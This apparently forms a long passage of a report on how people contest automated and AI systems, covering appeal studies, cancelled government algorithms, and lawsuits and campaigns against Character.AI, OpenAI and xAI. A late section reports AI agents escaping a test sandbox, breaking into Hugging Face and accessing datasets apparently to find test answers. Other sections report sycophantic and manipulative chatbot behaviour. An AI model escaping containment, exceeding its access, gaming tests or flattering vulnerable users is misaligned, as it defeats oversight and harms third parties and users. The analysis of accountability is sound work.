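Experiments on appeals have often measured how people feel about a decision. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) used a large online experiment to compare several forms of appeal against content moderation with no appeal at all. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision seemed and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings. In their written appeals, many participants objected to automation or to moderation itself as well as to the particular decision. Someone reviewing a single post could not have resolved those broader objections.

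In a later experiment, reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan application scenario and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could contest it. Participants judged the procedure fairer when the applicant could contest the decision, but human oversight had no detectable effect. The two studies may disagree because their settings differ. People may expect a lender to reconsider a loan but have little hope that a social media company will listen.

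Neither experiment shows whether appeals correct mistakes. People could rate a polite procedure as fair even if it upheld every bad decision. UnitedHealth reversed nearly all the nursing-facility denials it reconsidered, yet those patients may still feel badly treated. To find out how well appeals correct mistakes, researchers would need to include decisions they knew were wrong and count how many were corrected under each kind of appeal.

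In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. KFF found that insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in private plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of the other two has automatic outside review. The inspector general has suggested that insurers look more carefully when they know an outsider will check the case. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited because patients were not assigned to the plans at random, and the three groups also differ in age, health and the care they request.

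### When appeals change more than one decision

A successful appeal changes the wider system only if somebody has to apply the result to other cases. Nobody had to do this after tribunals ruled against Robodebt. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that it paid claims just before they reached a court. If so, it avoided a precedent that could have helped other patients.

Pooling the results of appeals can put pressure on an insurer even when no single appeal sets a precedent. One overturned denial looks like an isolated mistake, but when 95% of appeals succeed across 19 insurers, something is clearly wrong with the first review. In July 2026, a month after the inspector general published that figure, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) cited the findings in a letter to UnitedHealthcare's chief executive about the company's denials. But the problem may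 not have been fixed. The inspector general had also recommended that the agency running Medicare address whatever was causing so many reversals, and the agency neither clearly accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

Reporting requirements help only if the figures are detailed enough. Since March 2026, US insurers in several programmes have had to post their denial and appeal rates online, but they can give percentages without the underlying counts. An insurer that reports 0% of denials overturned may have rejected every appeal or received none. The rates also combine all kinds of care, so a problem with nursing facilities may not show in an average made up mostly of routine scans. The government is testing more detailed reporting for Medicare Advantage and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

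Without these conditions, appeals can protect a bad system by satisfying the people most likely to challenge it. An insurer that pays everyone who appeals and nobody else may save money, and it can cite its generous appeals process when criticized. Appeals can also fail when too many people need them at once, which is why England abandoned its plan to correct exam grades through appeals.

### When software writes the appeal

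Writing an appeal takes time and some knowledge of the rules, which is one reason so few people appeal. Since 2024, tools such as Fight Health Insurance have used language models to draft appeal letters for patients from their denial notices and medical details. These tools could have a large effect on Medicare Advantage because so few denials are appealed now.

If such tools had doubled the share of denials appealed in 2024, from 11.5% to 23%, insurers would have received about 470,000 more appeals. If the extra cases were weaker and only 40% succeeded, the overall success rate would have fallen from about 81% to 60%, but insurers would have overturned nearly 190,000 more denials. An insurer could still cite the lower success rate as proof that software was producing frivolous appeals.

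The success rates that makers of these tools advertise need the same caution as any other appeal statistic. If patients who use a tool win 80% of their appeals, they do about as well as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2024 anyway. To show that the tool helps, its makers would have to compare similar patients with and without it, and also count users who wouldn't otherwise have appealed.

Institutions can respond to the extra volume by hiring more reviewers, making fewer bad decisions, or making appeals harder. They can also use software to review the letters that software wrote, but then the patient may never reach a person who can overrule the first decision. The Digital Services Act rules out fully automated decisions on complaints. It also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. That protects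 reviewers from spam, but a user whose drafting tool produces unfounded complaints could lose access to the process when they have a good case.

Better letters also can't help if the insurer ignores the outcome of the appeal. Under the practice alleged in the nH Predict case, a patient who wins an appeal is soon denied coverage again. A drafting tool could write the next appeal within minutes, but the patient would still have to wait for an answer and might have to pay for the nursing home in the meantime.

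## What studies of many contested systems found

Insurers have to report how many appeals they receive, but nobody keeps a similar count of campaigns against whole systems. Researchers have instead collected cases themselves, mostly from news reports, court records and databases of AI incidents.

### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues listed 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked researchers and civil society groups in each country for examples and searched for more in the media and government documents. They then examined 12 systems in detail, four each in child welfare, fraud detection and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

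The most common factor was doubt within government about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Including rarer factors, such as official reviews and problems with suppliers, Redden and colleagues recorded 147 instances, an average of more than two per system. Their figures therefore can't show how many systems protest or press coverage alone would have stopped.

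The high figure for effectiveness suggests that challenges succeed more easily when the owner already has doubts, as the Dutch ministry had about SyRI. Sometimes the owner initiated the scrutiny. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, a predictive policing program, invited outside experts to evaluate it and then decided not to keep it.

Only ten of the 19 cases of legal action were legal challenges. The other nine were votes by city councils to ban a technology. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still pending, and one concerned a system that ended before the court could rule. The absence of failed challenges does not show how likely a claimant is to win, because a system that survived a lawsuit would not appear on a list of cancelled systems.

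Eighteen of the 61 entries were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Only the other 43 were systems that a government had definitely begun to develop, test or use. Redden and colleagues doubted whether all 18 bans preceded any use, since police could have tried Clearview AI's face-search service without telling anyone.

### Forty campaigns to end a system

Johnson and colleagues included campaigns that hadn't succeeded and covered companies as well as governments. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems in their sample, and the other 16 were still in use when the study came out in 2024.

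They divide a campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People first discover that a system exists or causes harm, then gather evidence about it and publicise what they find. The system's owner responds to critics, or refuses to, and decides whether to repair the system, abandon it or leave it unchanged. "Death" covers what happens afterwards to the technology and the people it affected. A campaign can repeat or skip phases.

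Pittsburgh began testing a predictive policing model with Carnegie Mellon University researchers in February 2017 without telling residents. The public found out 20 months later, when the researchers published a paper about it. Students requested official records, which showed that nobody had meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods where police used the model. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the students' petition gathered about 3,600 signatures, and the city said the pilot had ended. The council banned predictive policing that September.

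The phases describe campaigns better than they predict results, because an unsuccessful campaign can also go through most of them. In Jordan, Human Rights Watch investigated a cash-assistance program that ranks poor households using 57 indicators, which the government won't disclose. The group interviewed officials and got international press coverage. After complaints, the government had stopped using the algorithm to set payment amounts, but still used it to decide who was eligible.

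### What made some systems fall faster

Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who often didn't know about them. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot sees it immediately and can post a screenshot. Two days after one such post, the National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would shut down its chatbot. When police compare a person's face with a database, that person may never find out.

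Johnson and colleagues write that owners were also "significantly" more likely to respond to highly visible cases, but they give no figures. Zoom's virtual backgrounds tended to work badly for people with darker skin, and the company didn't reply to complaints until one went viral. It then invited the person who had posted that complaint to a private call, so other users never learned what the company had promised.

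Owners could drop a chatbot more easily than a formula that other procedures depended on. When courts ruled against home-care formulas, officials had to find another way to allocate care.

Public notice can let people object before anything depends on the system. At Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn, the landlord planned to install facial recognition to control entry. Tenants worked with a legal group and protested outside, and the landlord dropped the plan in 2019. The tenants couldn't have avoided the system once it was running, but they knew about it in advance and lived in the same buildings, so they could organise much more easily than the scattered people listed in a police database.

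Pi and colleagues reached similar conclusions from the 43 disputes they studied. They list abandonment as an outcome in 16, seven of which ended in the year they began. The quick cases usually involved an obvious harm, an owner who was clearly responsible and a cheap alternative. They argue that a strong campaign can't make up for the lack of an alternative or the lack of anyone able to enforce a decision.

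It is less certain that having a clearly responsible owner matters. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. Only 48 had an official response on record, partly because the editors didn't start labelling responses until 2023. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response. Deepfakes, whose makers were mostly unknown, seemed to produce the strongest demand for new laws. Knowing who is responsible may help a claimant in court, but it may not make a company more willing to answer the public.

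The best-known victories took anywhere from four days to nearly six years:

| System | Main channel | Time from first use to change | Remedy | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's A-level model | Political pressure | 4 days | The higher of two grades | Teachers' grades |
| Arkansas home-care formula | Court | About 2 years | Temporary ban; later $460,000 for three people | New standardised assessment |
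| MiDAS, Michigan | Court | About 2 years | $21 million in refunds; $20 million settlement | Staff check fraud findings |
| Uber's automatic suspensions | Court and regulator | At least 4 years | Right to an explanation; fines not paid to drivers | Human review |
| Robodebt, Australia | Court, after tribunal appeals | Over 4 years | Refunds; settlements of A$112 million and up to A$475 million | No debts from averaging alone |
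| UK visa tool | Court, but withdrawn before a hearing | About 5 years | None for past applicants | Redesign promised |
| Idaho care budgets | Court | At least 5 years | Earlier budgets restored | Earlier budgets until a new tool is ready |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Court | 5 to 6 years | None for individuals | Ordinary risk-based checks |

Courts account for only part of the delay. SyRI had been legal for more than three years before anyone sued, and Robodebt had been running for about as long before it was challenged in court. Once the lawsuits began, the SyRI judgment came in less than two years, and the Australian government stopped relying on averaging within a year. Idaho's case, however, was slow even after it reached court.

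### Why most owners stopped by choice

Owners chose to shut down most of the abandoned systems in Johnson and colleagues' sample, and every case that depended on a court or regulator took much longer. An owner can switch off a chatbot in an afternoon, which ends the bad publicity and sets no precedent, while a claimant has to find a lawyer, obtain evidence and often wait for appeals.

But this comparison exaggerates how slow the law is. Owners who are willing to give in usually do so before a judge rules, so the cases that courts decide tend to involve the most stubborn owners. The comparison also makes "choice" look freer than it was. The Home Office, for example, chose to withdraw its visa tool only after campaigners had taken it to court.

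Few owners explain why they stopped, and their explanations may be incomplete. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reports that Stanford University publicly cited only running costs when it took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation. The paper also includes a survey of 28 people who work on AI systems. They described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five more that they thought should have been. Technical difficulties were a factor in 14 of the 17, ethical concerns in three and legal concerns in one.

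Many of the 12 ended before launch, so no outsider could have contested them. The survey is small, but it shows that organisations drop a lot of software for their own reasons. Some of the cancellations that campaigners count as victories might have happened anyway.

### Systems that came back

PredPol began as a research project at the University of California, Los Angeles and became a company selling software that predicted where crimes would happen. Los Angeles police used it for about nine years. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, researched its effects on Black and Latino neighbourhoods and pressed for a review by the police department's inspector general. The review found a range of problems. The police stopped using PredPol in 2020.

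The company renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". Some other cities had also dropped its software, but public records showed that the company had contracts with dozens more, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's technology and continued to offer versions of it. Johnson and colleagues include PredPol among their 24 abandoned products because they count a product as abandoned if at least one customer has dropped it, though the term describes what happened in Los Angeles better than what happened to the product overall.

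A legal ban can stop a city from switching to another supplier. San Francisco passed the first municipal ban on facial recognition in May 2019, after a campaign by 26 local organisations. The law banned its use by city agencies, including the police, and required public approval for new surveillance tools. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed a month later with a unanimous vote, and Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities with bans. Many organisations that restricted the technology cited the *Gender Shades* audit. Johnson and colleagues found that city bans took far less time than suing under existing law.

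Bans have their own weaknesses. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that San Francisco's police had evaded the city's ban by getting civilians to run searches for them. In March that year, the city's voters also weakened oversight by letting police use new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval. New York's police had their own rule against using Clearview, but in June 2024 a fire marshal ran a Clearview search for them to identify a protester. A judge dismissed the resulting case a year later, citing the surveillance misconduct.

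How successful other challenges appear depends on when a study ends. Johnson and colleagues used Missouri's home-care formula to illustrate the benefits of early notice, because outsiders found its faults before the state began using it. Pi and colleagues report that Missouri had switched to the new formula by October 2024, though fewer people had lost care than the early projections suggested. In Idaho, a court held the state in contempt in March 2025 for failing to carry out the 2017 settlement and appointed an official to supervise it.

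### How few owners made amends

Johnson and colleagues found only a few owners that revisited an abandoned system's past decisions, including England's exam boards and the state of Idaho. No owner in their sample compensated anyone for psychological harm or for being demeaned.

Their short list of payments wrongly includes €30,000 for each Dutch family falsely accused of benefits fraud. That money went to victims of the childcare benefits scandal, but the Dutch system in their sample is SyRI.

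Pi and colleagues list compensation or restitution in seven of their 43 disputes. One concerns McDonald's time-tracking software, which workers said cheated them out of wages. The case summary describes the proceedings as still under way. *What Comes After Harm? (2025)* calls reparation for harm by AI systems underexplored.

The pattern makes sense given that owners choose whether to stop using a system. Stopping ends the criticism without reopening thousands of old decisions, each of which could lead to a claim. The settlements in Australia and Michigan, by contrast, came from lawsuits that asked for money.

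### Why there is no success rate

The percentages reported in these studies vary widely. Owners abandoned 60% of the systems in Johnson and colleagues' sample and 37% of those in Pi and colleagues', although the two samples share many cases. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 19 countries, and the challengers won 102 of the 120 that had ended, or 85%. Chappidi and Singh found a much lower figure, with 91 abandoned systems among 2,109 entries in another incident database, or about 4%.

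These figures can't be read as the chance that a new campaign will succeed. Johnson and colleagues, like Pi and colleagues, stopped adding cases once new ones no longer revealed new themes. That is a sensible way to find out what kinds of things happen, but the proportions depend on which cases the researchers happened to pick.

Stewart's 85% win rate is a clear example of selection on success. The sources included enforcement actions published by regulators and cases tracked by advocacy groups, and both are likely to favour wins. Challengers who obtained some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 finished cases, while those who obtained none won one of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding may also widen the gap. Stewart coded every case alone and counted challengers as having partial evidence if they could make a specific, testable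 claim, which people with strong cases can usually do.

The 4% figure, by contrast, understates how often contested systems are abandoned. Many entries in an incident database describe a scam or an accident after which nobody asked an owner to abandon a system. Chappidi and Singh could also find only the abandonments that someone had reported.

Researchers can't tell from a list of abandoned systems how often people succeed when they contest one. Suppose owners abandon 20 systems after people contest them. A researcher who collects only abandoned systems would find the same 20 whether people had contested 100 systems or 1,000, so the success rate could be 20% or 2%. The list would still be useful for learning how the winners won, but many of the losers may have done the same things.

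Most of the evidence also comes from rich countries. Redden and colleagues studied only those countries, and Johnson and colleagues searched in English, though they tried to find cases elsewhere. Pi and colleagues' sample includes disputes in Argentina, Brazil, India and Jordan, none of which ended in abandonment. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a more international sample would include more disputes that don't end in abandonment.

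Court records have the advantage of including defeats, but they cover only the harms that people sue over. *Visible to the Court* (2026) analysed 559 American federal court opinions involving AI and found a mismatch between the harms people litigate and those that incident databases document.

Measuring a real success rate would require a list of systems made before anyone knew which ones would cause trouble, such as every system that a group of governments started using in a given year. Researchers would record each complaint, lawsuit and protest, including those that got no answer. They would decide in advance what counts as success, and count reversed decisions, repairs, abandonment and compensation separately. They would also need to follow each system for perhaps ten years to catch cases like Missouri's.

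These studies would need to track uncontested systems too. If, for example, owners abandon 20% of contested systems within ten years but also 10% of similar uncontested ones, contestation may explain only about half of the abandonments of contested systems. The comparison would still be rough, because people probably contest the worst systems, which owners have more reason to drop anyway.

Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York have set up public registers of government algorithms, which could provide the starting list. Redden and colleagues recommended that all levels of government keep one. A study based on such registers would still leave out private companies and any system an agency failed to register.

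## What outsiders have changed at companies that build general-purpose AI

A public register of government algorithms wouldn't include the companies that build general-purpose AI, but since 2024 bereaved parents, devoted users, charities, state governments and neighbours of data centres have all made demands of these companies. Some got a response within days. It is often hard to tell whether the company was responding to them or to someone else pressing it at the same time.

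### The families who sued Character.AI

Character.AI lets users create chatbots with invented personalities and talk to them. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) summarises her complaint, which alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Other families then brought similar suits.

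In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case continue. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write as speech. The judge wasn't prepared to accept this so early in the case, and allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product with a dangerous design, so Garcia didn't have to show that anyone at the company had chosen the chatbot's words.

The company had already started changing the app. Around the time Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up that would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. It later added a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

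The families deserve much of the credit for this, but others were also pressing the company. In the two months before the announcement, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, California had passed a law on them, and two US senators had proposed banning them for minors. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Much of that attention came from the lawsuits, though, and Garcia had testified in the Senate. It seems likely that the families started the process and that regulators made it hard for the company to stop at pop-ups.

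Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued because of its close ties to the company, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families. The court dismissed Garcia's case that October, so no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

### Who gets the chats when the company fails

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy, but the company couldn't cover its running costs and might have failed without them.

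In bankruptcy, the company planned to sell its platform, including users' chat histories, to raise money for its creditors. The families' suits hadn't dealt with this problem. The company had more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to a California attorney general's press release described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Some users had confided in chatbots that posed as therapists. Jones recounts that one of these chatbots told testers anything they shared would stay "just between you and me".

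Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. warned the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. The company replied that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. The states and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the judge. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge didn't require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. The Trustee appointed one on 18 November.

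By then Character.AI had named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated one day earlier that wanted to keep its backer secret. On 20 November the coalition, which had grown to 42 attorneys general, objected to the sale. The judge let the bid go forward only if the company named its backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

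Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that adults' accounts and chats would move to the new owner so that people could keep using the service, but that under-18s' accounts and data would not. The judge still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

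Less than two weeks after the states objected, the company announced that it would leave the minors' accounts out of the transfer, which meets one of the states' main concerns. The company hasn't said that it did this because of the objection. Some children will have claimed to be adults when they signed up, though, and their chats may transfer with everyone else's.

The states had also asked the judge to exclude any models trained on sensitive data. This may matter more, because Character.AI acknowledges that it trains its models on users' conversations, and deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Jones points to two earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy both the data they had improperly collected and the algorithms they had built with it. One was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app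 for children. The winning bidder is nevertheless buying Character.AI's models, among other assets.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation. They asked for damages, and for ChatGPT to check users' ages, have parental controls and automatically end conversations about self-harm. OpenAI later denied that it was responsible for his death.

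On the day the parents sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it announced parental controls, and it launched them at the end of September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. The company said this work was already under way, which may be true, but the lawsuit probably still affected the timing. The controls depend on a parent setting them up and a teenager agreeing to the link, so we can't tell from their launch how many teenagers are safer.

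MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two legal groups filed seven more suits on one day in November 2025, on behalf of both teenagers and adults. The groups claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

States have since joined in. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation and is trying to make Altman personally liable. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that by November at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI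 replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

So far, OpenAI has changed its product before any ruling on whether it is liable. A parent who mainly wanted other children to be safer has made some progress. But OpenAI chose the safeguards itself, and it can weaken them again unless a court orders it to keep them.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

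Other people wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. When the company released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users complained on Reddit and X that the new model was colder. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a friend or partner. On 8 August Altman said paying subscribers would get it back, and they did within days.

Few contests in this field have an outcome with such a clear cause. Altman answered the complaints directly, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers wanted more time and preferred its warmth. These users had unusual leverage because they were paying customers who could cancel, and OpenAI still had the model running. Free users, who had less leverage, didn't get GPT-4o back.

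The victory lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company didn't change its mind. They had at least gained two weeks' notice, and OpenAI said their feedback had shaped the personality of its newer models.

This was certainly contestation, though it is less clear whether it was oversight. It rests on the reasonable principle that a company shouldn't encourage people to rely on a product and then remove it overnight. Users are also the best judges of how a sudden change affects their work.

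But overseeing a system means checking whether it does harm, including harm its users don't notice or don't mind. The users who wanted GPT-4o back knew mostly about their own conversations. Many of them valued its warmth, which is hard to separate from the flattery that the November lawsuits blamed for serious harm. Someone whose attachment to a chatbot is damaging them may well be among the people who fight hardest to keep it.

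Users' approval can be misleading, as OpenAI had found earlier that year. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and users' complaints helped persuade the company to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check.

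Some people affected by the model also never used it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suit by a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used GPT-4o to write fake clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. A poll of satisfied subscribers would leave her out. I therefore think the August protest was useful feedback and a fair demand for notice, but a poor guide to whether OpenAI should have kept the model.

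### The campaign over who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make advanced AI benefit humanity. It later set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. The company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it.

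Several groups tried to stop this. A coalition of California charities, unions and community groups argued that OpenAI was taking assets that belonged to the public. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief to a federal court, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. Later that month, other former staff joined law professors and AI researchers in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They mattered because state attorneys general supervise charities' assets, and OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware.

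On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Companies rarely explain a reversal so openly. The explanation is plausible, because the campaigners supplied the legal arguments and much of the public attention, and the attorneys general could have gone to court to block the deal.

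The charities and former staff can't claim the whole result, because OpenAI also had good reason to want a plan that would survive Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and ran a competitor, xAI, was suing to stop the restructuring. In a court filing that April, OpenAI (2025) complained of a "relentless" campaign by Musk, including harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets.

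The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model. On safety and security questions, directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its structure.

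This was a lot for outsiders with no shares or board seat to win, but the campaigners didn't get everything. The new structure removed the limit on investors' profits, the foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, and nearly the same people sat on the boards of both. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, a press release from May 2026, the coalition of more than 50 organisations said the deal hadn't adequately protected the nonprofit's mission. It asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the deal in light of evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

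The conditions also depend on people using them. If a safety committee never holds back a model, the public can't easily tell whether the committee found nothing wrong or was too close to the company to object.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

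California attorney general Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises POLITICO's reporting, notes that he had signed the restructuring agreement a year earlier and that it required security commitments from OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco.

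The suit relies on two general state laws. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that the attack was foreseeable. It says that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

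The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If that is right, outsiders relying on OpenAI's publications would have known of no more than about a third of them. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

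OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

The state wants an order that would make OpenAI change its practices, repayment of money it obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court could reach a very different total by counting, for instance, the number of people misled. Still, the order to change its practices is probably the most serious threat to OpenAI.

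By 26 August, before Bonta announced his investigation, OpenAI had said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The suit therefore can't have prompted the changes the company has made so far. The break-in and Hugging Face's discovery of it explain them better. The investigation's contribution seems to be the figure of 80 incidents, which the public might otherwise not have learned.

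### Neighbours against data centres

Local opposition to data centres has stopped more projects than any of the campaigns above. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, searches news reports, public filings and social media for disputes in the United States. In its first report, published in 2025, it estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion worth over about two years. It put the combined figure for the second quarter of 2025 alone at $98 billion.

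These totals use the values that developers announced, so one enormous project can outweigh dozens of small ones. They also include delayed projects, which may still open. Counting only cancelled projects avoids both problems. Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, reviewed press reports and public records and found at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Some of those developers may also have had trouble finding power or customers.

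Heatmap also estimated that developers eventually cancel about 40% of the projects that face sustained opposition. If that is roughly right, neighbours who keep opposing a data centre often succeed. This makes sense because, like the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, they have early notice and live near one another, and because local officials who depend on their votes often have to approve the site. But groups are probably more likely to persist when they have some chance of winning, so the figure doesn't apply to every group that starts a petition.

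The dispute over xAI in Memphis shows how much harder it is to contest a data centre once it is running. In 2024 Musk's company opened its Colossus supercomputer in a former factory in the south-west of the city. The site is near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry and polluted air. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them without an air permit, on the theory that temporary turbines didn't need one for their first year.

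Residents and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group, wanted the turbines shut down. In early 2025 the law center photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines, though xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. Thermal images suggested that nearly all 35 were running. This outside audit made the dispute national news. In June the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act.

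On 2 July 2025 the county health department granted the permit for 15 turbines, with enforceable limits on their emissions, and xAI removed some of the others. Residents had gained both of these changes, but they hadn't stopped the project. xAI might have removed those turbines anyway, since it had applied for the permit months before the NAACP's notice and had always described some turbines as a stopgap until it got more grid power. The effect on the air is also disputed. Tests that the city paid for found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they didn't cover ozone, one of the residents' main worries.

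The company then installed more turbines for a second site just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators again let temporary turbines run without a permit. In February 2026 the NAACP gave notice that it would sue over those too.

Disputes like this one are about land, power, water and air, and seldom about how a model behaves. Six days after xAI got its Memphis permit, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X. Nothing in the permit could have prevented that, and meeting all of the residents' demands would not have required any change to Grok's output. Widespread opposition might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but a company that loses one site can usually look for another.

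### Many users, rich owners and short-lived products

Each Robodebt notice stated an amount, and everyone who received one could point to the same faulty method. Harm from a chatbot is harder to show because it is spread across private conversations that all differ. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so that is about 1.2 million people. ChatGPT presumably didn't make most of them suicidal, and it may have helped some. A family that sues has to show what the chatbot contributed in one case, usually from a chat log and without knowing how it answered other users.

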